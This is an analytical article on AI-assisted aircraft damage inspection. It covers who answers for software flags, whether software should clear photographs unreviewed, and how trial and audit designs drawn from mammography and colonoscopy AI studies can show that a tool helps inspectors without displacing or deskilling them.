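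These records can also make inspectors afraid to disagree with the software, because they show who rejected which flag. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, asks for protection against the use of pilots' data to punish them. Inspectors have the same reason to ask for that protection. An airline could use the records to improve the process while barring managers from ranking inspectors by how often they agree with the software.

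Some disagreements between the inspector and the software need a second person. If an inspector rejects a flag for a possible crack in a critical part, a colleague can examine the spot without first hearing the inspector's opinion. The rule for these second checks has to be narrow enough for staff to follow, because on a night shift the colleague may be at another airport. The inspectors in the flight 1175 case had a rule for referring unclear indications but didn't use it. A fixed trigger, such as any rejected crack flag on a listed part, doesn't depend on the inspector feeling unsure.

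Someone also has to control changes to the software. Raising the flagging threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 can remove flags across a whole fleet with no visible sign, so a manager who needs aircraft back sooner shouldn't be able to make that change alone. The airline's engineering department can run each new version or threshold on the same set of pictures, compare the misses and false alarms, and approve the change in writing. This review will delay useful corrections.

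### One lightning strike

This example is invented but follows the kind of process that Delta and others describe. An airliner lands at night after its crew reports a lightning strike. A drone takes 400 photographs of the upper fuselage, wings and tail. The software marks three as too blurred to use, and the drone operator retakes them. The inspector examines the belly and the undersides of the wings from the ground, because the drone's route doesn't include them.

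The inspector then goes through all 400 photographs with the flags hidden and notices two small burn pits on the nose. Lightning that enters an aircraft also leaves it, so there is probably another mark elsewhere. The inspector looks closely at the extremities and finds a fastener head that looks slightly melted at the tip of the right tailplane, the small wing at the tail.

When the inspector turns on the flags, one appears on each of the two pits and one on a dark spot on the fuselage roof, but none on the fastener. The inspector can't tell from the photograph whether the spot is a burn or dirt, so they go up on a lift and wipe it. The spot comes off, so the inspector rejects the flag.

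At the tail, the fastener is damaged beyond the limits in the manual. The surrounding panel is composite and could have separated layers underneath, so the inspector asks for an ultrasonic test, which finds nothing. A mechanic replaces the fastener. The record keeps the flags and the findings apart:

| Place | Software's score (threshold 0.5) | Inspector's first look | Inspector's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
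| Nose, two pits | 0.93 and 0.88, both flagged | Possible lightning damage | Lightning damage, measured and within limits |
| Fuselage roof, dark spot | 0.71, flagged | Nothing noted | No damage: dirt, wiped off |
| Right tailplane tip, fastener | 0.34, not flagged | Possible lightning damage | Lightning damage beyond limits, fastener replaced |

A sensible division of responsibility would look like this:

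| Step | What the record contains | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing the required areas | Map of the pictures, including the three retaken | Drone operator |
| Choosing the software version and threshold | Version number, threshold and written approval | Airline's engineering department |
| Judging the marks and the areas without marks | Pictures opened, first look, findings and reasons | Inspector |
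| Testing the panel | Method, equipment and result | Ultrasonic technician |
| Replacing the fastener | Part, procedure and signature | Mechanic |
| Returning the aircraft to service | Signed release | The authorised person who signs it |

The supplier is contractually responsible to the airline for the software's performance, but under US law the airline remains primarily responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness.

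Suppose the inspector had missed the fastener too. The inspector's signature would still cover the tail, but the record would show that the software scored the fastener at 0.34, so a threshold of 0.3 would have flagged it. The record might also show that the inspector had only four seconds to examine the picture because the flight was due out. An investigator could then question the airline's threshold and schedule as well as the inspector's work.

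### Should software clear pictures?

The inspector found the fastener because someone still looked at every photograph. The drone companies want software to remove the easy ones, and they have a reasonable case. If software cleared 300 of the 400, the search would take about 40 minutes instead of two and a half hours. Software also doesn't get tired. EASA notes that much maintenance happens at night and that people's attention varies over the day, and it expects AI to make inspections more consistent.

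A person's search of the unflagged pictures may also find very little. Suppose an airline does 500 inspections, in which there are 1,000 damaged places altogether. Looking through the 300 unflagged pictures from each inspection takes about 960 hours in total. If inspectors find only 20% of the unflagged damage, the value of that work depends on how much the software has already flagged:

| Damage the software flags | Places left unflagged | Places inspectors then find | Hours of searching per place found |
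|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 80 | 12 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 24 |
| 98% | 20 | 4 | 240 |

The airline might find more damage by spending those 960 hours on hands-on inspection of critical areas if it has the best software. If the software flags only 60% of the damage, the airline would miss 80 instances of damage by clearing the pictures.

The main objection to letting software clear pictures is that nobody sees what it missed. The airline gets no feedback on the misses, so its records can look better when the software misses more damage. A new paint scheme could double the misses without anyone complaining. The software may also clear the same crack at the next inspection. Calling these pictures "low risk" is misleading if it only means that the software gave them a low score, because a crack it can't recognize will also get a low score.

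The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and that AI in maintenance must meet the same standards as any other system in civil aviation. The first demand rules out letting software clear pictures on its own, even if it met those standards.

Supporters of letting the software clear low-risk pictures without an inspector's review would have to define low risk by the possible consequences of a miss as well as by the score. The inspector would still judge door corners and other critical areas. Supporters would also need to know how much damage of each size the software misses in the pictures it clears, and show that another inspection would catch that damage before it became dangerous. Unusable pictures could never count as clear, and the airline would have to stop clearing pictures if misses rose above an agreed limit.

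Random checks of cleared pictures would help, but if misses are rare, people have to check many pictures to measure how often they occur. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cleared pictures contains missed damage, people would have to check about 30,000 and find no missed damage. At 23 seconds each, that is about 190 hours of work. At 15 pictures per inspection, it would take 2,000 inspections. The checkers can overlook damage too, so some checks have to take place at the aircraft.

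EASA may be preparing a way to collect this kind of evidence. The personal blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarizes the opening chapters of the draft Issue 3, describes "shadow operations" that let developers gather real-world data. In a hangar, inspectors could continue to look at every picture while the software recorded which ones it would have cleared.

Those who want a person to see every picture would also have to show that inspectors, at their actual working speed, find a worthwhile share of the damage the AI didn't flag. The airline would have to provide enough time, breaks and staff to maintain that detection rate. If inspectors have six seconds per picture and find almost nothing, the rule mainly serves to justify their sign-off and does little to protect the aircraft.

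The case for letting AI clear images as crack-free is currently weak. J-DDL missed about 40% of the cracks in its test, and the suppliers that want AI to clear images haven't published results good enough to support doing so.

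## What evidence would show that a tool helps inspectors rather than displacing them?

A tool helps if inspectors miss fewer critical defects when they use it. It also helps if they miss no more than before but finish sooner or remove fewer sound parts. A tool displaces inspectors if they examine less of the aircraft, overrule it less often when it is wrong, or lose the skill to inspect without it. It also displaces them if an airline removes inspectors before anyone has shown that the tool can do their work.

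A tool can help inspectors and displace them at the same time. Inspectors might find more damage with the tool while slowly getting worse at finding it without, and nobody would notice until the tool failed or the airline bought aircraft the tool couldn't handle. An airline therefore has to test for both effects, and some of the measurements have to start before the tool arrives.

Two ways of inspecting never produce exactly the same misses, so the airline has to decide in advance how many extra misses it would tolerate in return for the time saved. Statisticians call this allowance a non-inferiority margin.

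Inspectors may reject fewer flags because the tool has improved or because they are relying less on their own judgement. To tell the difference, someone has to know which flags were wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 flags are wrong and an inspector rejects 18 of those 20. After a software update, only 5 in 100 are wrong and the inspector rejects 4 of them. Rejections have fallen by more than three quarters, mostly because the tool improved. The share of wrong flags the inspector caught fell from 90% to 80%, but with only five wrong flags, that drop could easily be chance.

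### Software alone, on aircraft it has never seen

The simplest test is to run the software on pictures of aircraft not used in its training and compare the areas it flags with known damage. A probability of detection (POD) demonstration is a test of this kind. Such tests can rule out a bad tool but can't show how inspectors would use a good one.

Breast cancer screening is a useful model for the design of these tests, though not evidence about aircraft, because radiologists also search large numbers of images for something rare. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on past examinations of 115,973 women at five British screening services. The team, which included Google researchers, used 39 months of follow-up for each woman, long enough to cover the next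 routine screening. The last column below is calculated from their percentages:

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Share the software flagged at the first screening | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first screening | 876 | 91.3% | 800 |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% | 84 |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% | 198 |
| **All** | **2,001** | **54.1%** | **1,082** |

The software detected 91% of the cancers found at the first screening, but 54% when cancers found later are included. The higher figure leaves out nearly all the cancers the radiologists missed, and the software missed most of those too.

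This is an example of verification bias, which arises when people mainly check places that someone or something has already reported. The lower figure isn't perfect either, because some of the later cancers may have been too small to see at the first screening or may not have existed yet.

### Checking the places without flags

On aircraft, the bias is strongest if staff check only the flagged places. Suppose a fleet has 100 damaged places and the software flags 70 of them. If staff check only those 70, they don't find the other 30, and the software seems to have missed nothing.

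Now suppose they also check a random tenth of the unflagged areas and find 3 more damaged places. Each of the 3 stands for about 10, because nobody looked at the other nine tenths, so the tool flagged an estimated 70 out of 100 damaged places. Adding only the 3 would give 70 out of 73, or 96%, which is still far too high. Because the estimate is based on so few finds, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 92%. Checking a larger share of the unflagged areas would narrow the range.

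The people who determine what damage is present shouldn't know where the tool placed its flags, or they may look harder there. They also need a better method than the one they are testing, such as eddy current or ultrasound. An engine overhaul is a good opportunity for this check, because a technician can film the blades with a borescope shortly before the engine comes apart, and someone else can then examine every blade on a bench.

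Damage found at a later inspection is also useful evidence, but someone has to work out whether it was already there during the earlier one. Engineers can estimate a crack's earlier length from its growth rate, but this doesn't work for a dent, which may have happened the day before.

A test based on damage beyond limits also needs reliable measurements. In *Enhancing Aircraft Engine Part Inspection Using a Handheld 3D Scanner*, Aust and Donskoy (2025) compared a scanner with a profile projector, an older instrument for measuring defects on engine parts. Gage R&R, a standard percentage for how much of the spread in measurements comes from the instrument and its users, was 39.9% for the projector and 8.5% for the scanner. Two people using the projector could more easily disagree about whether the same nick exceeds the limit, and the software's score would then depend on whose measurement the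 testers used. The comparison covers only measurement, so it doesn't show whether the scanner helps anyone find damage.

### The same inspectors, with and without the tool

The next stage is for inspectors to examine the same known damage twice, once with the tool and once without. Half should start with the tool, because if everyone worked unaided first, practice and memory would make the tool look better than it is. Waiting several weeks between the two rounds and changing the order of the pictures makes it harder to remember a particular crack.

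Comparing inspectors with themselves removes much of the variation between people, which was large among the Sandia inspectors. The defects that matter for the comparison are those that an inspector finds one way and misses the other. If p is the share found only with the tool and q is the share found only without it, the number of defects needed is about

n = (1.96 × √(p + q) + 0.84 × √(p + q − (p − q)²))² ÷ (p − q)²

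The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the tool made no difference, about 1 trial in 20 would still appear to show one. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. With p = 15% and q = 5%, the formula gives (1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.436)² ÷ 0.01, or about 155 defects.

In a trial of that size, inspectors would find about 23 defects only with the tool and 8 only without it. A split of 21 to 10 would just be significant by the usual approximation, but 20 to 11 wouldn't. The number needed changes quickly with the assumptions:

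| Found only with the tool | Found only without it | Net gain | Defects needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10 points | 77 |
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | 155 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 469 |
| 12% | 8% | 4 points | 979 |

The first two tools have the same net gain, but the second also makes inspectors miss damage they would have found unaided. Proving its benefit also requires testing it on twice as many defects. An airline should look at each newly missed defect. If several are cracks near doors, it may not want the tool even if inspectors find more defects overall.

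These numbers hold only if every comparison is independent. One inspector could judge all 155 defects, but the result would describe only that person. If several inspectors each judge about 20, each inspector's results will be partly alike, because someone who trusts the tool will tend to trust it throughout. With a correlation of 0.05 among each inspector's results, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many comparisons, or about 302. Kelly and colleagues used a version of the standard paired test that accounts for this clustering.

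The sets also need to include undamaged places. The testers should report the results for flagged and unflagged damage separately, because a large gain on flagged dents could otherwise hide a loss on unflagged cracks, as happened with misplaced boxes in the short experiments on chocolate moulds. Even a well-run trial of this kind can't show how inspectors search when damage is as rare as in their normal work.

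### Silent trials

A silent trial, like the shadow operations mentioned earlier, runs the software on real inspections without anyone using its output. Kelly and colleagues ran one on 9,266 examinations at 12 screening sites in London. They had set the software's thresholds using data from 2016, and by 2023 the images had changed. At one screening service, the software marked 11.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% for the first radiologist. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%.

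After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the software had been in live use, staff would have spent those two weeks handling two to three times as many recalls as radiologists normally make at that step. An airline running a similar trial could find the same problem with a new camera or paint scheme before inspectors had to deal with the extra flags.

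Silent trials can measure false alarms quickly, but measuring misses takes longer. The London examinations included only 73 cancers found at screening, and finding the missed ones takes years of follow-up. Silent trials also don't test for automation bias, because inspectors never see the flags. Japan Airlines' comparison of drone photographs with conventional inspection is at a similar early stage, but it concerns the photographs more than the flags.

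### MASAI: a randomized trial of a whole process

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. The researchers randomly assigned half of the women to the usual process, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, software marked suspicious areas and sent each mammogram to one radiologist if it was low-risk or to two if it was high-risk.

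The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. This is a good way to avoid verification bias, because a missed cancer can come to light whether or not the software flagged it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, gives the change in workload:

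| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Correct clearance of women without cancer | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading work | 44.2% less | – |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end was below the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit, so the trial showed that the new process was not unacceptably worse. It didn't show that the process reduced interval cancers. Even so, ecancer presents the 12% as an established reduction, and the introduction to an interview article by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) calls the decrease significant. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly describes it as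 nonsignificant.

By the definition used here, MASAI is evidence that a tool helps, because misses stayed within the agreed margin and the workload fell substantially. The margin is debatable, since an airline could reasonably accept a possible 18% increase in missed paint damage but not in missed cracks.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. The other 65 might have surfaced later, or some might never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Future screening rounds should help show which explanation is right. Aircraft inspectors could produce the same pattern by recording many more shallow dents, so a trial should count defects by severity and check whether later inspections find fewer missed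 defects.

The MASAI trial used one AI system and one type of mammography device in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. It also added marks to the images and removed a second reader at the same time, so it can't separate the effects of those two changes. It didn't measure how well the radiologists read mammograms without the software afterwards.

The most important difference for aviation is that the saving came from giving up a second reader, and many aircraft inspections have only one inspector to begin with. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study that is closer to this situation. Single readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, though the study didn't randomly assign women to the two kinds of reading. The review combines this study with MASAI and a third one, but advises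 against using the combined figure because the three studies addressed different questions. Similarly, a successful trial of software that marks possible damage in pictures wouldn't justify using software that withholds pictures from the inspector.

The third study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested a process much like having inspectors look before they see the AI's flags. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case with a high AI score then went to a joint review, even if both radiologists had passed it. The process did better than two radiologists alone.

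### Did colonoscopists lose skill?

People's skill can change without affecting their results while the tool is on, so they have to be tested with it off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in doctors who examine the bowel through a camera, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks polyps, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

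The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study's design doesn't rule out other explanations for the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The measure is a share of all patients, including those with no adenoma, so a change in the patients can lower it even if the doctors' skill hasn't changed. The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, but they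 couldn't adjust for everything, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

Rates fell the most at the centres where they were highest at the start. This could be because better doctors had more skill to lose, or because the starting rates came from unusually good months and then returned to normal. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is more than on days without it but less than the 28.4% before its introduction. If AI raises detection, something else may have lowered it on all days, such as different patients or a busier schedule. The doctors may also have become less attentive in general, with AI making up for only part of the decline. The difference from the earlier rate was not significant after adjustment, so chance may explain it too.

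Budzyń and colleagues later called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply printed with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It seems right to treat the work that way.

Two later studies found no lasting loss:

- In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients. The rates for less experienced doctors were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the last was no different from the first after adjustment.
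- In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without it didn't decline.

These studies contradict the Polish one less than they seem to. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a drop of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also tested doctors after the tool was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. People might search less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover once it is gone. Both later studies lasted long enough for doctors to improve with practice, which could hide a loss. By the last phase, the less experienced Norwegian doctors had been in the study for about two years on average.

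If regular use of a tool only makes inspectors less attentive, an airline might manage the problem with reminders and days without the tool. If inspectors lose the ability to recognize a crack, they need retraining. An airline should therefore test inspectors without the tool before introducing it and at regular intervals during its use, with new sets of known damage of equal difficulty each time. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

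### Rolling out the tool by hangar

The Polish result also raises a problem for trials that switch between working with and without a tool. If using the tool makes people worse without it, such a trial will exaggerate the tool's benefit. In Poland, a comparison over the same dates would show AI raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although detection had been 28.4% in the months before AI was introduced.

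An airline can reduce this risk by randomly assigning the tool to whole hangars instead of individual aircraft, so that inspectors in the control hangars never use it. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) used this design at US veterans' hospitals. The study covered over 334,000 colonoscopies, with 42 facilities randomly selected to receive the device and 97 serving as controls, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). Adenoma detection increased significantly whatever the doctor's skill level.

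Few airlines have that many hangars. With six, one unusual hangar could distort the result. The airline could instead introduce the tool in two hangars at a time, in random order, so that every hangar has results from before and after the change. This takes longer, and the airline has to keep all other equipment and procedures the same throughout.

A rollout also needs a point at which someone checks the results and can stop it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women in MASAI. Radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference wasn't quite significant, but it was enough to show that detection hadn't fallen. Missed critical cracks in aircraft are too rare to count this way, so the early check would have to use more common damage and the results from known cracks in the previous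 stages.

### Auditing after adoption

Once the tool is in regular use, random checks of unflagged areas can show whether misses are increasing. Suppose auditors choose 3,000 unflagged areas at random, examine each one closely and find no missed damage. If 0.1% of areas had missed damage, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of areas gives the same limit.

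Even within that limit, the software could miss a substantial share of the damage. In the earlier example of an aircraft with 2,000 tiles, the software left 1,951 unflagged. At a miss rate of 0.1%, about two of those would have damage. The software flagged nine damaged tiles, so its detection rate could be as low as 82%. If the software missed one damaged tile on every aircraft, the audit would still find no misses about 21% of the time.

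If the auditors find one miss, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%. If they find none but would notice only 70% of the damage present, the limit is about 0.14%. The areas also have to come from many aircraft, since 3,000 areas on two clean aircraft are weak evidence about the fleet. Critical areas need their own sample, because most randomly chosen areas will be plain skin.

Auditing the tool's flags is easier but can mislead after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography system on Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one, the share was about 45% in both versions. An airline that tested an update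 only on damage from its inspection records could see a similar improvement and be no better protected against the damage its inspectors miss.

To check whether inspectors still search unflagged pictures, the airline could insert old, unflagged photographs of known damage into their normal work, as airport authorities insert artificial threats into X-ray images. The software would have to reveal and remove these pictures before the inspector signs anything.

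### Where the saved hours go

A shorter inspection can mean more time for difficult areas, more aircraft per inspector or fewer inspectors. Speed figures don't show which of these happened. Aust and Donskoy report that the 3D scanner cut direct labour time by 75%, which is a benefit if the measurements are as good as they claim. Whether it helps the people measuring depends on how the company uses the time saved.

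Some of the work may also move to other people. Kelly and colleagues calculated what would happen if AI replaced the second radiologist. Ordinary readings would fall by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943, but readings to settle disagreements would rise by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Judging by the totals, the researchers counted each of these longer readings as five ordinary ones, which gave an overall saving of 32%. In some screening services, different staff do the two jobs, so one group would have less work and the other more. In a hangar, inspectors might spend less time on photographs while mechanics move more lifts and technicians do more eddy-current tests. An airline should count everyone's hours, including the time spent on false alarms.

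People can also describe the same result as support or replacement. Jessie Gommers, MASAI's first author, told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The radiologist Wendie Berg told Diagnostic Imaging that it was an excellent case for "replacing a human double reader". Both statements fit the trial, because a radiologist still read every mammogram, but most had one reader instead of two. This reduction isn't displacement as defined here, because the researchers tested it before recommending it.

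An airline should keep the same number of inspectors and the same time per aircraft throughout a trial. If it introduces the tool and cuts the night shift in the same month, nobody will be able to tell which change caused an increase in missed damage, just as the change in patients makes the Polish results hard to interpret. Before the trial starts, the airline could agree with its inspectors and their union on how to use any time saved and which results would justify a smaller team. A later staff cut needs its own test, because a tool that works well with 23 seconds per photograph may not work well with six.
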